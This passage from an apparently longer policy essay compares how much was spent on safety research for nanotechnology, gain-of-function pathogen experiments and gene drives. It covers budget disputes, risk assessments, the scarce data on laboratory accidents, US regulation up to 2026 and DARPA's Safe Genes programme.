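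Maynard's group, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, read the published project summaries and sorted the work into four grades:

- **High:** research specifically about the risks of nanotechnology
- **Substantial:** research on applications or basic science that also had a clear bearing on risk
- **Some:** research on applications that might produce useful safety data along the way
- **Marginal:** research that would add very little to knowledge of the risks

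Only 62 projects got the top grade, and the group estimated their cost at $12.8 million. One project with "some" relevance cost $402,601 a year and was developing an implantable data system for studying sleep in mice. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, at $28.6 million, was marginal. Even without the magnet laboratory, the projects add up to more than $68 million, so the government must have counted only part of some budgets. It did not publish a figure for each project, so outsiders could not check which parts it had counted.

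The group's own grading was also debatable. Its top grade included a $948,159 programme on asthma near the Mexican border, which made up 7 percent of the $12.8 million. The programme qualified because the group counted research that applied to nanoparticles from any source, including pollution. Counting only research on manufactured nanomaterials would have given an even lower total.

The government's narrower official figure, for projects whose primary purpose was to address the risks, was $37.7 million. The 22 projects that GAO rejected accounted for about 20 percent of that amount. The table compares the resulting totals for 2006 with a nanotechnology budget of $1.35 billion.

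| Who counted | What they counted | $ million | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard's group | High relevance, government list | 12.8 | 0.9% |
| Maynard's group | High relevance, its own longer list | 20.4 | 1.5% |
| Maynard's group | High or substantial relevance, government list | 28.9 | 2.1% |
| GAO | Official figure without the misclassified projects | about 30 | 2.2% |
| Government | Risk research as the primary purpose | 37.7 | 2.8% |
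| Maynard's group | High or substantial relevance, its own longer list | 37.8 | 2.8% |
| Government | All 246 projects | 68 | 5.0% |

The four totals between $28.9 million and $37.8 million are fairly close, given that three organisations produced them. Most of the dispute was about projects with more than one purpose, which would also be hard to classify in a count of AI computing power. Even the government's largest total was only half of what Maynard wanted.

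Maynard also compared the US figure of $13 million with about $24 million in Europe, of which the European Union provided about $13 million and individual countries the rest. Both figures came from officially published lists of projects, but his group had found relevant American work that the US government had missed. Including that work shrinks the gap from $11 million to about $3 million. The larger gap was therefore partly a result of poor American record-keeping, which Maynard also complained about.

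### The officials' defence

Maynard accepted that all 246 projects had some relevance to safety and that the government was right to list them. Officials had compiled the list to find out which safety questions existing research might help to answer, so it made sense to include a broad range of projects. For example, an inspector can use an instrument designed to count nanotubes for a manufacturer to measure how many are in the factory's air. The mistake was to present the whole list as money invested in safety. Russell himself used the narrower definition when he told the Senate that funding had more than doubled, from $35 million in 2005 to the $76 million requested for 2009.

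Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist, co-chaired the council of science advisers that reviewed the initiative for the president. He called a fixed percentage "arbitrary" and said it was not feasible to label projects as exclusively safety research. He also expected safety's share of the budget to keep rising without a rule, as companies took over more of the applied research. In its April 2008 assessment, his council called proposals to reserve a percentage "misguided", because they might take money away from useful applications and even from research on risk. A quota could have reduced risk research if agencies had met it by relabelling projects they were already funding, since they would then have had less reason to pay for new ones.

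Denison (2007), in *Questions for the Record to Dr. Richard A. Denison*, had already answered some of these arguments on behalf of Environmental Defense. He wanted safety researchers and developers to share results and test the same materials. But he thought risk research had to start from a specific question about risk and have a separate budget. He also wanted health and environmental scientists to direct the work, independently of the officials who promoted the technology. He pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible model, since it has had its own research office since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. This seems a better answer to relabelling than a percentage, because it changes who decides which work counts as risk research.

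The officials' strongest argument was administrative. As the National Academies' *NNI and the Genesis of the EHS Strategy* explains, the initiative funds no research itself, and its budget is the sum of what its member agencies spend. The Defense Department spent $424 million on nanotechnology in 2006. A tenth of that would have exceeded the government's entire official total for safety research, and it would have gone to a department with little experience of regulating consumer products. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers, had only $3.8 million for nanotechnology. Maynard recognised the problem and wanted a way to move money from rich agencies to those with the right expertise. Without such transfers, a 10 percent rule would have left much of the safety money with agencies that lacked that expertise.

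### What happened to the 10 percent floor

In his testimony, Maynard praised a draft bill that would have made one coordinator responsible for ensuring that safety research received at least 10 percent of the initiative's budget. The White House opposed the requirement. On 7 May 2008, three weeks after the hearing, the House science committee approved the bill without it.

Even the weaker bill never became law. The House passed it by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate did not act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The House passed a nearly identical bill in February 2009, and the Senate again did not act. In 2010 the House committee put the provisions into a larger science bill, but the Senate removed them before that bill became law. Further attempts in 2014 and 2015 stalled in committee. The service's summaries of the bills from 2009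 onwards mention safety coordinators, research plans and public databases of projects, but do not mention a minimum percentage.

Officials did not want a fixed share even for their own coordination office. In 2010, under a new administration, the president's science council recommended giving the office 0.3 percent of nanotechnology funding. The office would have received $5.5 million in 2011 instead of $2.9 million. The agencies replied that its budget should depend on what it needed to do each year.

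### The safety share, 2006 to 2026

The next table shows the official figures for safety research in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2014 are from the Congressional Research Service, which updated the series to 2016 in a later primer on nanotechnology. The last three rows are from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

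| Fiscal year | Safety research | Total budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351.2 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554.4 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574.3 | 6.5% |
| 2015 | 96.7 | 1,496.3 | 6.5% |
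| 2016 (estimate) | 94.1 | 1,434.7 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

From 2006 to 2016 the government reported spending about $925 million on safety research, or 5.2 percent of the total. The share never reached 10 percent. It peaked at 7.4 percent in 2013, more because of cuts elsewhere than because of new safety money. Safety spending rose by 5 percent that year while the whole budget fell by 17 percent. The government began using new budget categories in 2013, so the figures before and after are not perfectly comparable.

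The calls may have contributed to the increase, but spending on safety research had already grown by 80 percent between 2006 and 2008, before anyone could have acted on Maynard's demand for 10 percent. Earlier appeals are a more plausible cause of that growth. When Congress added $511 million for nanotechnology in 2009 to stimulate the economy, only $12 million, or 2.3 percent, went to safety research.

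Kvamme predicted that the share would keep rising, and it did until 2013. By 2024, the total nanotechnology budget was 57 percent larger than in 2016, while the amount reported for safety was 43 percent smaller. Some of this drop may come from another change of category, since the government now reports "responsible development" instead of environment, health and safety. But by 2025 the whole category had fallen below the $50 million that Maynard had wanted for targeted research alone, even without adjusting for inflation. A 10 percent floor would have required $225 million in 2024.

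The official figures also remained unreliable. GAO later reviewed the 2010 data and found that for 18 percent of the projects it examined, it was unclear whether risk was the main concern, the same proportion it had rejected for 2006 (22 out of 119). Agencies still lacked detailed guidance on what to report. They did become more open, since the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Listing of FY 2009 nanotechnology-related environmental, health, and safety research projects* gives the kind of project-by-project information Maynard had requested.

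### The National Research Council's verdicts

The initiative asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its 2008 strategy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008) welcomed the findings, released that December. Pew was hardly neutral, having helped to launch Maynard's project, but the review itself was severe. The Congressional Research Service quotes its conclusion that the document "does not describe a strategy". The document had no clear objectives, no way to measure progress and no estimate of what the research would cost. The reviewers also found that the government was spending far less on specific safety questions than the document suggested, which supported Maynard's side of the accounting dispute.

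The National Research Council's *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009) recommended a national plan that would help industry and the public as well as federal agencies. The first official response, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), requested factual corrections. Five weeks later, officials publicly acknowledged that the recommendations were substantial and important. In 2011 they published a new strategy with goals for measurement, human exposure, human health, the environment and risk management.

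In 2012 the National Research Council published a research strategy of its own, at the EPA's request. The council wanted researchers to follow nanomaterials from production through use to waste, and to work out which properties make them harmful. Annual spending on safety research had almost tripled since 2006, but the council found that regulators and consumers "still lack the information needed" to make informed decisions. The extra money had produced more papers, but the president's science council also complained that year that the agencies' research was poorly connected to what policymakers needed to know.

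### What researchers learned about carbon nanotubes

In 2007 Kvamme told Congress that tests at Rice University had found no immediate harm from nanotubes injected into the bloodstream. Denison accused him of picking the reassuring results and cited a review of nearly 430 papers on nanoparticle toxicity, the "vast majority" of which reported some adverse effect. Neither argument is much help in judging the risk to factory workers. They are far more likely to inhale nanotubes than to be injected with them, and almost any substance will harm cells in a dish if the dose is high enough.

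The government's list for 2006 included more useful work. Six of the 62 highly relevant projects had carbon nanotubes in their titles, and together they cost about $1.4 million. NIOSH ran four of them, on lung damage, heart and blood vessel disease, and ways to measure nanotubes in air. In experiments on mice, NIOSH scientists found that nanotubes could inflame and scar the lungs.

To test whether shape could make nanotubes harmful in the way asbestos is, Poland, Duffin and colleagues (2008), including Maynard, injected long, short and tangled nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. The lining there resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and lesions similar to those from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones had little effect. This supported the theory that shape matters, but the small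 pilot study lasted only days, too short for cancer to develop, and did not test whether inhaled nanotubes would reach the lining around the lungs.

In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type of long, rigid carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It had too little evidence to classify the others. Japanese researchers later found that rats developed lung cancer after inhaling the same type for two years. The early concern was justified for at least one product, but researchers have not shown that carbon nanotubes in general behave like asbestos.

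### Limits, rules and products

The clearest practical result came in 2013, when NIOSH recommended that workers breathe no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day. It chose this level because it was the lowest its method could reliably measure. The limit depended on both animal experiments and the measurement research that officials and critics had struggled to classify. NIOSH cannot make its limits binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can set binding limits, but it did not adopt this one.

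The federal government made modest changes. The EPA used its existing powers over new chemicals to attach conditions to individual nanotube products, such as protective equipment for workers. In 2017 it required companies to report information about the nanomaterials they made or processed. Congress also passed a law in 2012 directing the Food and Drug Administration to expand its research on nanomaterials.

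It is harder to show that the research changed what companies sold. By the time Maynard testified, the number of consumer products containing nanomaterials had grown in two years from 212 to more than 600. Two studies had just shown that socks treated with silver nanoparticles released them in the wash. Silver is toxic to fish, and campaigners petitioned the EPA to regulate it. The agency had recently fined a maker of computer mice and keyboards more than $200,000, but the fine was for selling unregistered products with unproven claims about killing germs. The findings on nanotubes gave manufacturers a reason to choose short or tangled ones, or to seal the tubes inside solid materials. But customers buy nanotubes for their strength and conductivity, and no general American rule requires the safer shapes.

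NIOSH had produced the workplace limit with less than 1 percent of the federal nanotechnology budget, so which agency received the money probably mattered more than the overall percentage. Its nanotechnology funding was still $10.5 million in 2024, but the president's budget request for 2026 included none.

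## Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

When scientists began to argue about laboratory-made influenza viruses, there was hardly any research on laboratory accidents, whereas the argument over nanomaterials was partly about how to count tens of millions of dollars of safety research. The US government stopped funding the experiments for about three years while a contractor assessed their risks. The contractor found that almost nobody had measured how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories.

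### Bird flu in mammals

The H5N1 bird flu virus often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, told a scientific conference that his laboratory had made a version that could spread between mammals. A team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability.

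Critics feared that such a virus might escape, or that someone might release it on purpose. In January 2012 a group of influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium, according to a timeline by Third World Network, an advocacy group. They had stopped to give others time to discuss the work, rather than to wait for a particular safety result. They resumed work a year later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The US government released new rules for some of this research in February 2013, the month after the pause ended.

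The dispute continued in Europe, where the Dutch government had pushed Fouchier to apply for an export licence before publishing, and the European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission. In December 2013 other scientists and the Foundation for Vaccine Research responded with their own statement, which Scientific American covered in *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*.

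### The two statements of 2014

In the summer of 2014, several leading US laboratories disclosed accidents with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu. On 14 July, a group of 18 scientists, lawyers and campaigners calling itself the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement asking scientists to curtail experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. The group suggested a modern version of the 1975 Asilomar conference as a starting point.

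The group made the end of the moratorium conditional on a piece of safety research, the risk assessment. But it did not say who should pay for the assessment or how low the risk had to be before work could resume. Its members were mostly asking other people to stop, unlike the biologists who had paused their own recombinant DNA research in 1974.

Within weeks, 36 scientists, including Fouchier, replied under the name Scientists for Science. They were confident that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely. They argued that the results of such research are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes its risks and benefits hard to weigh accurately. Biologists had few rules to follow in 1975, but by 2014 they already faced extensive regulation and review by safety committees. The signatories thought well-run and well-staffed laboratories were a better defence than limits on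 the types of experiment.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist in the Cambridge group, conceded the point about regulation in Stanford Medicine's *5 questions David Relman on risks of creating new pathogens* (2014), but wanted people outside science to have a say because they also faced the risks.

The two camps disagreed less than their names suggest. Both wanted a meeting to discuss the risks, though Scientists for Science insisted on a neutral host. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, signed both statements. In comments in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author wrote that they saw important benefits in the experiments, worried about safety and had never supported a moratorium.

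The Cambridge group warned that incidents with regulated pathogens happened more than twice a week in American laboratories. Most incidents infect nobody, so this rate is weak evidence of how likely a pandemic is. Opponents claimed that good laboratories kept the risk low, but they didn't quantify it either.

### Gryphon's assessment

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to recommend a policy, and NIH commissioned an independent assessment to inform the board. Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm published its draft in December.

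Gryphon Scientific's draft report was about a thousand pages long. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that critics had less than a month to respond, so he analysed only the chapter on accidents.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the project's leader, Casagrande (2016), described three separate assessments, covering the risk of accidents, the risk of theft and other deliberate acts, and the benefits. The analysts asked how much riskier a modified virus was than the natural one, and what benefits the experiments offered that other research did not.

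For accidents, the analysts simulated chains of events, such as a worker spilling a sample, becoming infected and then infecting someone at home. A change to a virus could raise the risk by making a local outbreak more likely to escape control or by making a global outbreak worse, and the analysts multiplied the two effects. For one type of modified seasonal influenza, they estimated that a local outbreak was 2 to 3 times more likely to escape control and that a global outbreak would cause 10 times as many deaths, so the risk rose 20- to 30-fold. They did not know whether the extra illnesses would add to the normal flu season or replace part of it.

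Their main findings gave each side something:

- Only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.
- Making an influenza virus more transmissible raised both the chance of an outbreak and the damage it would do.
- Stricter containment might offset the added risk from modified seasonal influenza.
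- A deliberate act that secretly infected one member of the public would pose as much risk as accidents do, even if it happened only once in 50 to 200 years.
- Several kinds of gain-of-function research had "critical benefits", including research that made influenza more transmissible.

Most modified strains were still less dangerous than the worst natural strain from a past pandemic. Casagrande therefore asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on modified strains while still funding work on natural ones that posed more risk. Nobody had set a maximum acceptable risk for either, so it was unclear whether a 20-fold increase in risk was a reason to cancel an experiment or only to wear a better respirator.

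### Accidents nobody had counted

NIH had also asked Gryphon for the absolute risk, meaning the actual chance of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they couldn't supply it because human error was the main source of risk, and there was almost no data on human error in biology laboratories.

Most laboratory accidents begin when someone drops, spills or cuts something. Workers also make mistakes more often than equipment fails. In one set of scenarios, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to the alarm as an exhaust fan was to break. If a worker panics after an exposure or doesn't report it, one infection can become many.

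The analysts found only one source of error rates measured in biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took all other rates from other industries, mainly nuclear power and aerospace. This makes their estimates of absolute risk unreliable. Comparisons between two viruses are less affected, because the same worker would presumably make the same mistakes with both, so much of the error cancels out.

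Records of past accidents were also poor. The United States had several partial reporting systems but no comprehensive one, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database that included near misses, like the one American aviation has used since the 1970s. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The accident rate later fell to about a third of its early-1970s level, although better aircraft presumably contributed too.

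These gaps weaken both of the 2014 statements. The assessment the Cambridge group got was quantitative only in relative terms, so it only partly met the group's milestone. Scientists for Science had called safe operation and effective staffing "our most important line of defense", but hardly anyone had measured how well these worked.

### Experiments as a form of safety research

Fouchier's defenders regard the experiments themselves as safety research. Health agencies find far more bird flu viruses than they can make vaccines against. If laboratory work shows which changes help a virus spread between mammals, surveillance teams can look for those changes in the wild and prioritize the strains that have them. Experiments that make viruses grow better can also speed up vaccine production.

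Critics reply that safer methods can answer many of the same questions. Researchers can compare the genes of viruses from infected people and animals, work with weakened strains, or study single viral proteins, which cannot infect anyone. Some critics also cite the Nuremberg Code of research ethics, which requires experiments on people to yield results that no other method could provide. They think experiments that make pathogens more dangerous should meet at least as high a standard, because the people an escaped virus might infect have not volunteered.

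The defenders are right that the alternatives are limited. Studying a single protein can show how a virus attaches to a cell, but not whether the complete virus would spread. Their case is strongest for vaccine production, where a faster-growing strain is useful straight away. It is weaker for transmissibility, because the same change may behave differently in the next wild strain, and a warning about it helps only if surveillance teams collect viruses quickly enough to act on it. Gryphon found critical benefits, which supports the defenders, but it did not establish that those benefits outweighed the risks, because its analysts had no estimate of absolute risk to compare them with.

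Supporters and opponents of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous can both accept research on laboratory accidents without settling their disagreement. This research gives pathogens no new abilities, and it would make work on natural pathogens safer as well.

### Asking for a tenth of one percent

In 2016 Casagrande argued that biology should invest at least as much in studying human error as the nuclear, chemical and transport industries did, because a pandemic could do more harm than any accident in those industries. His later requests were much smaller. The table compares them with the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most American research on pathogens.

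| Year | Annual request | Share of NIAID's budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5 million | 0.1% | Research and tracking of accidents |
| 2019 | $10 million | just under 0.2% | Research, through NIOSH |
| 2023 | $60 million | about 1% | Research, standards and training |

The first request was for 0.1 percent, compared with the 10 percent that Maynard had wanted for nanotechnology. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, explained that the field had too few researchers to use more money at first. He chose NIOSH, the workplace safety institute that had produced the exposure limit for carbon nanotubes. The money would pay for fairly simple studies, such as how often people contaminate their hands when they remove gloves, or whether the different containment equipment in European laboratories makes them safer.

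Casagrande's company sold this kind of analysis, so he stood to gain. Some of his arguments also overstated his case. In 2017 he and Ritterson compared their $5 million with about $2 billion for safety agencies in other industries, but much of that pays for regulation, as he acknowledged two years later. A fairer comparison is the $150 million or more that one road safety agency spent on research each year, which is still far more than he wanted.

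He also suggested that a fifth of laboratory workers might cause four-fifths of the harm, in which case retraining or removing them would reduce the risk of a serious accident by 80 percent. Accident records alone could not confirm this. If 100 equally careful workers had 10 accidents in a year, at most 10 people would account for all of them, even though they were no less careful than the rest. Researchers would have to show that the same people kept making mistakes.

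The sums were small, but the funding did not come. A federal task force had recommended applied biosafety research in 2009, and two national strategies repeated the idea before Casagrande's 2019 paper. In *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (April 2023), Casagrande said there had been "nearly no funding" for decades and that no federal agency was in charge of biosafety. There is no official count, like the one for nanotechnology, to check his claim against. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) also described accident reporting as inadequate and said improving it would take political will and money.

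The nearest thing to a national programme was the Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative, which grew out of an executive order on biotechnology that President Biden signed in September 2022. Two government departments published its plan more than two years later. The HHS and DHS's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative Plan for the Bioeconomy* (2024) recommended more applied biosafety research. In the Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center's *An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research* (2025), published a month after the plan, researchers at Texas A&M University were still calling for an independent agency to oversee pathogen research, fund biosafety studies and collect accident reports without punishing those who reported them.

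### From review to prohibition

Policy on the experiments moved faster than research on accidents. In January 2017 the White House told agencies how to review proposals for research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own review framework that December, and NIH lifted the funding pause. The biosecurity board had recommended a database of accidents and near misses, partly at Gryphon's urging, but the White House guidance did not provide for one.

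Reviewers therefore had to judge the risk of each proposal without the data that Gryphon had lacked. Many scientists were also uneasy that the government did not evaluate the proposals in public.

The Covid-19 pandemic increased the pressure for tighter rules. Scientists disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident or infected animals, but the United States had funded work in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist in the Cambridge group, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but disliked how little the public would learn about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who has warned against impeding useful research, was also fairly positive.

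That policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but it never took effect. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Agencies suspended projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

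The U.S. government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", whereas earlier policies had mostly required review. To meet the definition, research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

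A researcher whose work only has the potential to meet this definition must first complete a risk-benefit assessment with a university committee. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose all federal life science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that receive no federal money, because covering it would require a new law.

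Whether work is banned or subject to review therefore depends largely on whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" or merely possible. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, said the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement (ASM, 2026) that ending some of the research covered would impede the response to future outbreaks.

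The suspended projects give their fears some support. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, 40 projects paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under the policy, such projects stay suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is working. The policy set deadlines of October 2026 for the review body, November for guidance to universities, and January 2027 for universities to have their own committees.

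The policy includes no budget for research on laboratory accidents, although the risk-benefit assessments it requires need evidence from such research. A separate NIH proposal might supply some of it. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the successors to the agency's 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all biohazards. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the incidents institutions would have to report include confirmed and possible laboratory infections and any incident at the two highest containment levels.

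Those reports would cover only institutions with NIH support. Analysts also could not use them alone to calculate how often a procedure goes wrong, because they would need to know how many times people carried it out safely, and laboratories do not normally report that.

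## Gene drives and mirror life

On 17 July 2014, three days after the Cambridge Working Group asked scientists to curtail work on potential pandemic pathogens, biologists at Harvard published *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014). The paper explained how to spread a genetic change through a wild species and proposed ways to reverse it, before anyone had made the technology work. Ten years later, two of these biologists, Kevin Esvelt and George Church, joined 36 other scientists in warning about mirror-image bacteria, which are probably at least a decade away, and this time they opposed building the technology at all.

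When biologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, they could already do the experiments that worried them. Researchers working on gene drives and mirror life had a chance to start safety work before they could do such experiments.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A new gene on one chromosome therefore reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive beats these odds by copying itself. The design that Esvelt and colleagues described contains a gene for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a gene for a guide molecule that steers Cas9 to one place in the DNA. It works in four steps:

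1. An animal inherits the drive from one parent and an ordinary chromosome from the other.
2. In the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary chromosome at the spot where the drive would sit.
3. The cell repairs the cut using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now have the drive, so nearly all the eggs or sperm do too.

Suppose 10 mosquitoes in a population of 1,000 carry one copy of a new gene. The gene does no harm, the mosquitoes mate at random, and the population stays the same size, so each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average. The 10 carriers have 20 offspring. Under ordinary inheritance, about 10 of these get the gene. If the gene is a drive that carriers pass on 95 percent of the time, about 19 get it.

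| Generation | Carriers per 1,000, ordinary gene | Carriers per 1,000, gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 10 | 123 |
| 6 | 10 | 375 |
| 8 | 10 | 811 |
| 10 | 10 | 996 |

The number of carriers almost doubles each generation until they are common. Starting from one carrier in a million instead of one in a hundred would add only about 14 generations. Real populations are scattered and drives often weaken their carriers, so Esvelt and colleagues expected a drive to take several dozen generations to spread. That could take a year or less for some invertebrates but centuries for long-lived animals. Drives don't work in bacteria or viruses, which do not reproduce sexually.

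A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it, as long as the harm is smaller than the advantage in inheritance. A suppression drive uses this to shrink a population, for example by disrupting a gene that females need to be fertile. Females with one disrupted copy can still breed, so the drive spreads, but those with two are sterile. Once sterile females are common, the population collapses.

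### Safeguards on paper

The biologist Austin Burt had proposed drives of this general kind in 2003, but the cutting enzymes available then were very hard to aim at a new target. Cas9 removed that obstacle. Esvelt and colleagues thought that any laboratory experienced with Cas9 could attempt a drive, and that somebody was bound to try it in mosquitoes because of malaria. They proposed three main safeguards:

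- a reversal drive, released later to overwrite the changes made by an earlier drive
- an immunising drive, which alters the target sequence in advance so that an unwanted drive cannot cut it
- a precision drive, which cuts only a sequence unique to one species or local population

They admitted that a reversal drive might restore the DNA without undoing the ecological damage.

Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published recommendations for policymakers on the same day with Esvelt and eight others. They wanted researchers to build and test matching immunising and reversal drives alongside every drive that might spread in the wild, and to run the first tests in places where the target species did not live. They also proposed a milestone condition, that no one release a drive without evidence that a specific reversal drive for it worked.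 But they asked for no specific sum of money, and no agency had clear authority to enforce the condition. American regulators would have treated a drive as a veterinary medicine, so even the developer of a drive meant to wipe out a species would have had to prove it safe for the animal.

The head start was short, because within a year Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, had made a gene drive work in fruit flies. Only one person handled the flies, in an insectary secure enough for mosquitoes carrying human diseases. These precautions were careful, but they relied on physical barriers, which one mistake can breach.

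In July 2015 Gantz, Bier, Esvelt and 24 other scientists agreed on interim rules for laboratories. They disagreed about how much precaution was necessary, but all recommended at least two strict forms of confinement wherever possible. Besides using physical barriers, a laboratory could work somewhere the species does not live in the wild, or aim the drive at an artificial sequence not found in wild animals. It could also split the drive by putting the Cas9 gene elsewhere in the DNA. Animals then inherit Cas9 in the ordinary way, so after an escape it stays rare and the rest of the drive soon runs out of animals in which it can copy itself.

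Using two methods is much safer than using one because their failure rates multiply, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. The scientists also asked laboratories to send each other DNA or instructions instead of live drive-carrying organisms until formal rules existed. Unlike the 1974 group, they did not ask anyone to stop. Four of them, including Esvelt, Gantz and Bier, were inventors on related patent filings, so they had reasons to want the work to continue under rules that the public would trust.

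The US National Academies published recommendations on gene drive research in 2016, and organisations that sponsor or support the research adopted shared principles the next year, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research.

### Safe Genes

The largest safety programme came from the US military. DARPA, the Defense Department agency that had run the seismic research of the 1960s as ARPA, announced Safe Genes in September 2016. Its manager, Renee Wegrzyn, said that an agency so keen on genome engineering had to be "just as aggressive with tools to reverse those changes", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*. Here the funder itself came very close to calling for comparable effort.

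DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) announced $65 million over four years, or about $16 million a year. This was substantial, but far less than the agency's spending on synthetic biology, which was more than $100 million in 2014 by one estimate cited in Scientific American.

DARPA wanted ways to control when and where gene editors work, drugs that block them, and methods for removing engineered genes from a population. Nobody was to release any organisms. DARPA chose seven teams and in 2019 kept four for the second phase.

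| Team leader's institution | Main work | Kept in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Institute | Chemicals that switch gene editing on and off, including drives in a malaria mosquito | Yes |
| Harvard Medical School | Detecting and reversing mutations caused by radiation | No |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Measuring and limiting unintended edits, and regulating mosquito drives | Yes |
| MIT | Drives that stop spreading by themselves | No |
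| North Carolina State University | Drives for invasive rodents that affect only one local population | No |
| University of California, Berkeley | Proteins that block gene editing, and gene editing as a treatment for viruses | Yes |
| University of California, Riverside | Reversible drives in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* | Yes |

Only five of the seven projects involved gene drives, so DARPA was spending less than the $65 million to make them safe. Two teams were also supposed to create new drives, in rodents and in *Aedes* mosquitoes. A reversible drive is safer than an irreversible one, but building one still adds to what people can do. DARPA did not see this as a problem, and promised in its *Safe Genes* call for proposals that a "safety first" approach would "foster, and even accelerate, responsible innovation".

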